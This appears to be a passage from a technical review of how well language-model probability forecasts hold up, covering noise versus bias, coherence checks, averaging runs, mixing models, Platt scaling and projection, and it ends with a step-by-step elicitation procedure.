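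All five versions gained most from lower bias, though only barely for Beta(8,8). People in the earlier forecasting tournament had improved mostly by becoming less noisy. One likely reason for the difference is that the untrained model gave too few low probabilities, while only 28.5% of the test events happened. The share in the training questions was 27.0%, so the model may partly have learned how often such questions resolve "yes". On questions with a different base rate, the gain from lower bias could be smaller.

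Turtel and colleagues suggest that a noisy forecaster with little bias may be a good choice when users can combine repeated forecasts. However, BIN noise includes errors that are the same in every run, which combining forecasts doesn't remove. Taking the median of the five answers to each question lowered the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179. If the variation between runs is roughly normal, this drop implies that the answers to one question have a standard deviation of about 0.10 and that run noise makes up only about 5% of the model's Brier score.

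The decomposition depends on the BIN model's assumptions and covers one language model and one set of questions. The versions also wrote answers of very different lengths, from an average of 363 tokens for the spherical version to 2,692 for Beta(8,8), which had the worst Brier score and calibration of the five. The reward probably explains its poor scores better than the length does, since Beta(8,8) provides little incentive to get low probabilities right.

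### Longer reasoning and the variance share

*The Hot Mess of AI* studies the effect of length directly, using tasks with known right answers. These include science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems, and questions about how an AI should behave. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. On the multiple-choice questions, the larger models gave a probability for each option.

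Each question had at least 30 runs, so the correction for a small number of runs is unimportant. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the prompt showed different solved examples in each run, so the variance includes some effects of changing the prompt.

The main result concerns the variance share, or "error-incoherence", over all questions:

variance share = sum of variances over all questions / sum of total errors over all questions

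A model can have a higher variance share than another even if its answers aren't more variable. Suppose one model has a squared bias of 0.15 and a variance of 0.05, so its total error is 0.20 and its variance share is 25%. If a better model has a squared bias of 0.05 and the same variance, its total error is only 0.10, but its variance share is 50%.

The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning in all the models. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain this. The study therefore split the runs of each science question at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had a clearly higher variance share, although both groups were about equally accurate.

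Giving models a larger reasoning budget, by contrast, slightly lowered the variance share in all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. Runs that happen to be long may be those in which a model tries several approaches and settles on one almost by chance, while a larger budget may give it more opportunity to notice and correct mistakes. The study didn't test these explanations.

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions, but on the hardest ones it stayed level or rose, with a lot of scatter. Bias shrank faster than variance on those questions, as in the example above. A larger model's remaining mistakes on hard questions may therefore be less predictable.

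*Latent Coherence* found no link between reasoning length and incoherence when it compared different wordings of the same question. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. The variance share compares repeated answers to one question with the right answer, while a residual compares answers to different questions with one another. A model that gives the same wrong probability every time has no variance but can have a large residual.

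Still, noisier answers should produce larger residuals, so one might expect at least a weak correlation between noise and residual size. Potash's experiment could have missed it. For Grok 4.7, for example, the confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.07 to 0.28. The tasks also differ, since many of Potash's questions require a calculation that takes about the same steps each time.

Comparing different questions gives no clear pattern either. Claude Haiku 5.5's residuals tended to be larger on questions that led to longer reasoning (correlation 0.25), while GPT-6.1 Sol's tended to be smaller (correlation −0.22).

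Reasoning length doesn't seem to have much effect on bias in simulated coin tosses. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) asked models to simulate tossing coins with a stated chance of heads and compared the results with that chance. GPT-4.1-nano and the open model Qwen-2.5 72B showed similar biases under different limits on reasoning length.

### Does incoherence signal inaccuracy?

Coherent forecasts can be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. In *Latent Coherence*, GPT-6.1 Sol had the smallest average residual, 0.08, but its direct answers missed the truth by 0.34 in log-odds, or about 8 percentage points for probabilities near 0.5. (Some of this error is unavoidable, since many questions used words such as "usually" instead of figures.)

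Even so, incoherent forecasters may tend to be less accurate. If they are, measuring incoherence could help researchers assess long-term forecasts years before the outcomes are known.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) first tested this idea on a large scale for forecasts by language models in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They used ten checks and measured each violation by the profit a trader could make from it. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.5 and its opposite 0.6. The trader treats these numbers as market prices and can move them. Moving the event's price from 0.5 to p earns ln(p/0.5) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/0.5) if it doesn't, where a negative result is a loss. The same rule applies to the opposite's price, so moving it from 0.6 to q earns ln(q/0.6) if the opposite happens and ln((1 − q)/0.4) if it doesn't.

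The trader's best choice is to move the event to about 0.45 and its opposite to 0.55. If the event happens, the profit is:

ln(0.4495/0.5) + ln(0.4495/0.4) = −0.106 + 0.117 ≈ 0.01

If it doesn't happen, the profit is the same. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, but they would earn the trader 0.057, because the measure treats errors near 0 and 1 as more serious. (Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage measure limits the total bet instead and gives 0.05 for the first pair, so profits from the two studies aren't comparable.)

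They tested forecasters built on eight models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini, on questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. The table shows how strongly the trader's profit correlated with the Brier score across forecasters. A positive number means less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
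| A and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, B is at least as probable | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| P(A and B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) is within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
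| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Law of total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two rules about conditional probabilities gave the strongest correlations on both sets of questions. For the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, the correlation had the wrong sign on the news questions. There were few forecasters, so the individual correlations are uncertain.

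Better models are often both more coherent and more accurate, which could explain much of the link between the two. For comparison, Paleka and colleagues correlated the Brier scores with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. These correlations were 0.55 and 0.38, only a little lower than those for all checks combined. A second measure of incoherence, the number of standard deviations between a violation and what a coherent simulation would produce, correlated more strongly with the Brier scores, at 0.85 and 0.66.

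Andrews and Sarkar found a stronger link between incoherence and inaccuracy in 2026. They asked 15 models about next-day stock returns, and the rank correlation between the guaranteed profit and the Brier score was 0.91. The more incoherent models were usually less accurate, but the differences in accuracy were small. The profit varied about a hundredfold between models, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

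Some of these models had training data from after the forecast dates. A model that had memorized the outcomes would be both more accurate and more coherent, which could inflate the correlation. All the questions also concerned stock returns, so the correlation may not hold for other subjects.

GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model in that study, gave the same answer in all five runs to 95% of the questions, so noise is unlikely to explain its incoherence. Its forecasts of news events in Turtel and colleagues' study varied much more. The stock questions came with 60 past returns from which the model could calculate a starting estimate, while the news questions required more judgment.

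Potash found that larger residuals go with larger errors within every model. This is better evidence than comparisons between models for deciding which of one model's answers to trust.

If incoherent forecasts tend to be less accurate, making them coherent might improve them. Paleka and colleagues tried this with ArbitrageForecaster, which asks GPT-4o-mini a question and some logically related ones, finds the trader's best prices, and returns the new price for the original question. In the example above, it would change the forecast from 0.5 to 0.45. They also repeated the correction on its own results, up to four times. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the correction, but they didn't reliably become more coherent on other checks or more accurate.

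The trader's guaranteed profit comes from both questions together. If the event happens, moving its forecast from 0.5 to 0.45 makes that forecast worse, but the improvement in the other forecast makes up for it. ArbitrageForecaster returns only one of the two forecasts, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its output. The correction also adds no information about the event.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) warn that simply moving forecasts to the nearest coherent values can make them less accurate. They trained a second model to revise related forecasts together, using the reasoning behind them as well as the numbers. This improved the Brier score of a GPT-5.1 forecasting system by 9.3% and reduced its incoherence by 82% to 90%.

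## Trials of averaging, correction and training in forecasting systems

The most elaborate remedy researchers have tried is the model that Yuan and colleagues trained to revise related forecasts. The simplest is to ask the same question several times and average the answers. In theory, averaging removes noise but not bias, so the gain depends on how much of the error is noise.

### Averaging repeated runs

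*AIA Forecaster* tested averaging on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. Taking the mean of ten forecasts improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single forecast to 0.1140. The method of averaging made little difference, as the median scored 0.1138 and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts scored 0.1142.

The first two scores are enough to estimate the noise between runs. If runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the squared noise. The squared noise is therefore 0.0042/0.9, or about 0.0047, which makes the standard deviation about 0.07. From this we can work out the expected score for any number of runs:

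| Runs averaged | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1182 |
| 2 | 0.1159 |
| 5 | 0.1145 |
| 10 | 0.1140 |
| Unlimited | 0.1135 |

The developers saw the same diminishing returns on 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market. The score improved sharply from one forecast to five, but only a little from five to fifteen.

By this estimate, averaging unlimited runs would lower a single forecast's Brier score by 4%. The remaining 96% comes from bias and the uncertainty of the events themselves.

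Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, gained almost nothing from ten runs. They asked models which projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, while the projects were still open. Each model compared every project with every other one, in both orders, and the number of wins determined the ranking. The score is the rank correlation with the money raised, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing would achieve on average. Four cheaper models repeated the whole tournament ten times on 26 projects:

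| Model | One run | Ten runs combined |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 (chat) | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Grok 4 Fast (non-reasoning) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The average change was about −0.01, and every change was small enough to be due to chance. A single run of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort reached 0.69.

Csaszar and colleagues attribute the result to correlated errors. Ten runs with an error correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent runs, according to the formula for the average of correlated answers. The researchers chose 0.9 as a plausible figure and did not measure it.

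Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. On any one question, the random errors of different runs were practically uncorrelated. But each run also shared its model's typical error on that question, and these shared errors made up a median of 91% of the variance in error across questions. Averaging thirty runs therefore reduced a model's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the runs had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

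The Kickstarter tournament left especially little noise for averaging across runs to remove. Each run already combined 50 comparisons per project, which canceled out much of the random variation. All runs also used the same project summaries, whereas each agent in AIA Forecaster searched for its own evidence.

The two results also differ less than they appear to. Running AIA Forecaster ten times improved its Brier score by only 3.6%, and an improvement of that size would not be detectable in a ranking of 26 projects.

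### Making the answers differ

People can also benefit from averaging their own answers. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes and repeats a 2008 experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, in which participants answered eight general-knowledge questions and then unexpectedly had to give a second, different guess for each. In the original experiment, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess. The gain was larger for participants who gave their second guess three weeks later, presumably because they were less influenced by the first.

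A language model has no memory of earlier runs, so there is no need to wait three weeks between estimates. But its answers may vary too little for averaging to help, as can happen with people who have practiced a task. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, briefly showed people 50 to 100 asterisks and asked how many there were. Averaging each person's own estimates helped at first. After 12 practice trials with feedback, people were much more accurate and gave nearly the same answer each time, so averaging their own estimates no longer helped, although averaging across people still did.

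Making repeated answers more varied does not reliably improve their average. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* reports experiments in which people made their second guess from the perspective of someone who disagreed with them. This helped on the hardest questions, where first guesses tend to be far off, but not in general. Raising a language model's temperature also makes its answers more varied, but in Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests this changed the error of averaged answers by at most about 1%. A higher temperature increases the random error in each answer without affecting the error the answers share.

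Fortuna and Bertalanič had copies of a model see one another's answers and revise their own. After three rounds of answers, the spread within a team had fallen by 93%, but the shared error had hardly changed, so someone who saw only the final answers could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy. Copies that revised their answers alone improved at least as much as those in teams.

AIA Forecaster tested a supervising model that read the reasoning behind all ten forecasts. When the supervisor had to pick the best forecast, the Brier score was 0.1191. When it could write its own, the score was 0.1168, still worse than the plain mean's 0.1140. According to the developers, the supervisor gave too much weight to outliers. New evidence can reduce bias as well as noise, and the supervisor beat the mean, with a score of 0.1125, only when it could search for evidence on the points where the forecasts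 disagreed and the mean was kept unless the supervisor was highly confident.

### Mixing different models

Averaging forecasts from different models might also remove some bias, if the models make different mistakes. To compare their mistakes, Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors (probability minus outcome) had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. At that correlation, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

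This correlation doesn't show that the models share mistakes to the same degree. Two forecasters who both knew the true probability of every event would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, because their forecasts would miss each outcome by the same amount. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, but those come from an earlier study that used different questions.

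The average errors are clearer evidence of a shared mistake. All three models overestimated how often events happen, by 0.12, 0.07 and 0.14, so their average forecast was about 0.11 too high, compared with 0.07 for the best model alone. The models are old and had no access to search.

Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, used newer models with search and found more benefit from mixing. They explain it with an exact identity for squared errors:

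error of the average = average error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

Suppose two models forecast 0.6 and 0.8, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. Each forecast is 0.1 away from the average forecast of 0.7, so its squared distance from that average is 0.01. The squared error of the average forecast is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

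The identity implies that an average is never worse than its typical member, but it can be worse than its best member, which had an error of 0.04 in this example.

Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination used two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B specially trained in forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On their scale, always answering 0.5 scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best combination without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower, while leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was the third-best model on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other frontier models.

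The study is weaker evidence against relying on a single model. It allowed at most three forecasts per model, so a team of five forecasts from one model could not win. The calculation also used the average of three runs for each model, however many places the model had in the team, so a second place did not reduce noise further. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team using the same questions on which they measured its score, and they gave no confidence intervals.

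Other studies find that mixtures rarely beat the best model. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with averaging runs of each model separately, but none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than the best single-model team. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining all 20 models gave a worse ranking than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of multiple-choice questions, while the best model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer.

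However, users don't know in advance which model will be best. When Csaszar and colleagues repeated the tournament with new projects, the correlation between the models' rankings in the two rounds was only about 0.54. Mixing several good models is therefore a reasonable precaution for users who don't have the models' track records, even if the best model would outperform the mixture.

### Rescaling the forecasts

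Averaging can't correct a bias that all the runs share, such as staying too close to 0.5. AIA Forecaster's developers describe models that answer 0.6 when the evidence supports 0.85. They think this bias probably comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They correct for it with Platt scaling, which in its simplest form multiplies the log-odds of every forecast by a constant. They use √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work on combining forecasts.

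A forecast of 0.70 has log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Multiplying by √3 gives 1.47, or a probability of 0.81. The same calculation changes 0.30 to 0.19 and 0.90 to 0.98, and leaves 0.50 unchanged.

The correction helps only if the forecasts are too cautious. If events that the model puts at 0.70 happen 70% of the time, moving the forecast to 0.81 adds 0.11² = 0.012 to the expected Brier score. The change lowers the expected score if such events happen more than about 76% of the time, because their frequency is then closer to 0.81 than to 0.70.

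On ForecastBench, Platt scaling improved the score of the mean of ten forecasts from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging gave. Learning the scaling constant from other questions in the same set improved the score to 0.1071, but learning it from a different set improved it only to 0.1104, so how cautious the forecasts are apparently depends on the questions.

A year later, Yuan and colleagues applied the same correction, again with √3, to forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search. This time the Brier score rose by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. GPT-5.1's forecasts may have been less cautious than those of the earlier models, but the questions were also different.

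Another possible reason is that their formula rescales single forecasts instead of averages. Near 0.5, multiplying the log-odds by √3 also multiplies random differences between runs by √3, so a standard deviation of 0.10 becomes about 0.17 and the variance triples. Averaging first leaves much less noise to magnify. It also pulls forecasts toward the middle when runs disagree, which gives the rescaling more to correct.

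Platt scaling doesn't make forecasts coherent, and it can make coherent forecasts incoherent. If the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 before scaling, they still do afterwards. But three coherent probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.50, 0.19 and 0.08, which add up to 0.77.

### Moving forecasts to coherent values

Projection is the most direct way to remove incoherence. It replaces a set of forecasts with the coherent set that has the smallest total squared distance from the originals. If a model gives an event 0.5 and its opposite 0.6, projection subtracts 0.05 from each. The event's new forecast of 0.45 is the average of the direct answer (0.5) and the answer implied by the opposite (0.4). For complements, projection is thus a kind of averaging and can also reduce noise.

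Yuan and colleagues use an election to explain the drawback of projection. A model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. This is impossible because a win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so projection changes both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the first forecast was exactly right and projection makes it wrong.

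Even in the second case, the total squared error falls from 0.040 to 0.025, because the other forecast improves by more than this one worsens. Projection never increases the total squared distance from the true probabilities, since these are coherent, but it can move any single forecast further from its true probability, including the one the user cares about.

To compare remedies, Yuan and colleagues used 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. For each question, another model wrote related ones, about seven per group including the original. They asked about the opposite event, the other possible outcomes, and broader or narrower versions of the event. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately. The table shows how each remedy changed the Brier score on the original questions and the size of three kinds of violation. (The violations for opposites and for three or more outcomes are squared.)

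| Remedy | Brier score | Event and its opposite | Three or more outcomes | Broader and narrower events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −76% | −21% | −53% |
| Platt scaling with √3 | +1.7% | +61% | −5% | +5% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, instructed to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −89% | −90% | −83% |

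In the trial in the fourth row, GPT-5.1 received all the forecasts in a group along with the rules they had to satisfy. Its revised forecasts satisfied the rules perfectly but were less accurate than the originals.

The first row shows how much incoherence remains after averaging. If violations were pure noise, averaging ten independent runs would reduce the squared violations by 90%. For opposites, the reduction was 76%, so about 85% of the squared violation was noise. For three or more outcomes, the reduction was only 21%, so less than a quarter was noise. After ten runs were averaged, the total probability of these outcomes still typically differed from 1 by 0.42.

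A pull toward 0.5 may explain part of this difference. It cancels out when the probabilities of an event and its opposite are added, but with five outcomes, most of the probabilities are below 0.5, so the pull raises the total. In the noise-based models of human judgment, a pull of d = 0.1 would raise the sum of five coherent probabilities from 1 to 1.3, and averaging more runs would not change that.

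### Training a model to reconcile forecasts

Yuan and colleagues based their trained model on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. It takes all the questions in a group, the forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning as input and revises each forecast. They trained it to achieve a low Brier score and small violations while making only small changes to the original forecasts.

A version trained without the reasoning reduced violations almost as much as the full model, but its Brier score improved by only 2.7%. A version trained without the penalty for violations improved its Brier score by 9.7%, but its violations fell by only about 40% to 50%. The reasoning therefore seems to account for most of the gain in accuracy, and the penalty for much of the gain in coherence.

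Seeing related questions mattered less for accuracy. The full model improved the Brier score by 9.3%, while a version that instead read ten runs of the same question improved it by 8.9%. A plain average of ten runs improved it by 6.6%, and the full model's advantage over that average could be due to chance (p = 0.21). Its advantage in coherence was too large to be explained by chance. A simple average may therefore do about as well for a single forecast, but there is a stronger reason to use the trained model when several forecasts need to be consistent with each other.

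Training for accuracy alone can make a model less coherent. *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* studied small models that answer multiple-choice questions about images with a probability for each option. In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.98 to the correct answer, that a guitar was to the upper left of a dog. When the researchers merged this option with "bottom right", the model gave the merged option only 0.31.

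The violation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities after merging and those implied by the original answers. It averaged 14.8 percentage points in the smallest model. Standard training on correct answers raised that model's accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%, but also raised its violation to 19.3 points and its expected calibration error from 0.056 to 0.213. The training made the model more confident on each question separately, and nothing in it linked the answers across different versions of a question. A correction similar to Platt scaling lowered the original model's violation only to 14.6 points.

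The researchers then trained the model on regrouped versions of the same questions. The target for a merged option was the sum of the targets for its parts. This reduced the violation to 5.8 points and raised accuracy to 67.1%. The violation fell less, from 17.9 to 11.7 points, when merged options were written in a new way, with a slash instead of the word "or".

Yuan and colleagues' model became more coherent even without a penalty for violations, while the image model became less coherent. One likely reason is that their model receives all the related questions and forecasts together, while the image model receives only one question at a time.

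### A procedure for eliciting probabilities

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step follows from the results above or from earlier experiments.

1. Write the question so that its outcome will be clear, including the deadline. Record the exact prompt, the model version, the settings and the date. Decide in advance which differences count as noise. If colleagues would phrase the question in different ways, for example, the runs should include several wordings.

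2. Ask the question five times in separate conversations, with a new search each time if the model uses search. Five runs remove 80% of the squared noise, and ten remove 90%. For the five answers about the central bank at the start of this report, the average is 0.64 and its standard error is about 0.02. This is too imprecise to tell whether the long-run average is above or below an insurance threshold of 0.65. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 would take almost 80 runs, and by then bias would probably be the larger problem.

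3. Ask about the opposite event in five more runs. Suppose these answers average 0.42, with the same spread as before. They imply a probability of 0.58 for the original event, which is 0.06 below the direct answer. The standard error of this difference is about 0.03, so it could just about be chance. A clearly larger gap would point to persistent incoherence. The average of the two estimates, 0.61, is a reasonable compromise, but the gap is worth reporting too. If there are more than two possible outcomes, ask about each of them separately, because their totals can be far from 1 even when opposites add up well.

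4. Repeat the question with at least one other model of similar quality, preferably one whose past forecasts have differed from the first model's. Don't show either model the other's answers. If they disagree by much more than the noise between runs, compare their reasoning and look for the fact or assumption that separates them. A search that settles this point is likely to help more than further runs.

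5. Rescale the forecasts only if earlier forecasts by the same system, on similar questions with known outcomes, were too cautious or too extreme. Test the correction on questions that played no part in choosing it. Average first, then rescale, and make the forecasts coherent last, since rescaling can undo coherence.

6. Report the individual answers as well as the final number, with the number of runs, their spread and the size of any violation before correction. State how well calibrated the system was on earlier questions and how many there were. If no such record exists, say so, because the spread between runs is not a margin of error for the true probability.
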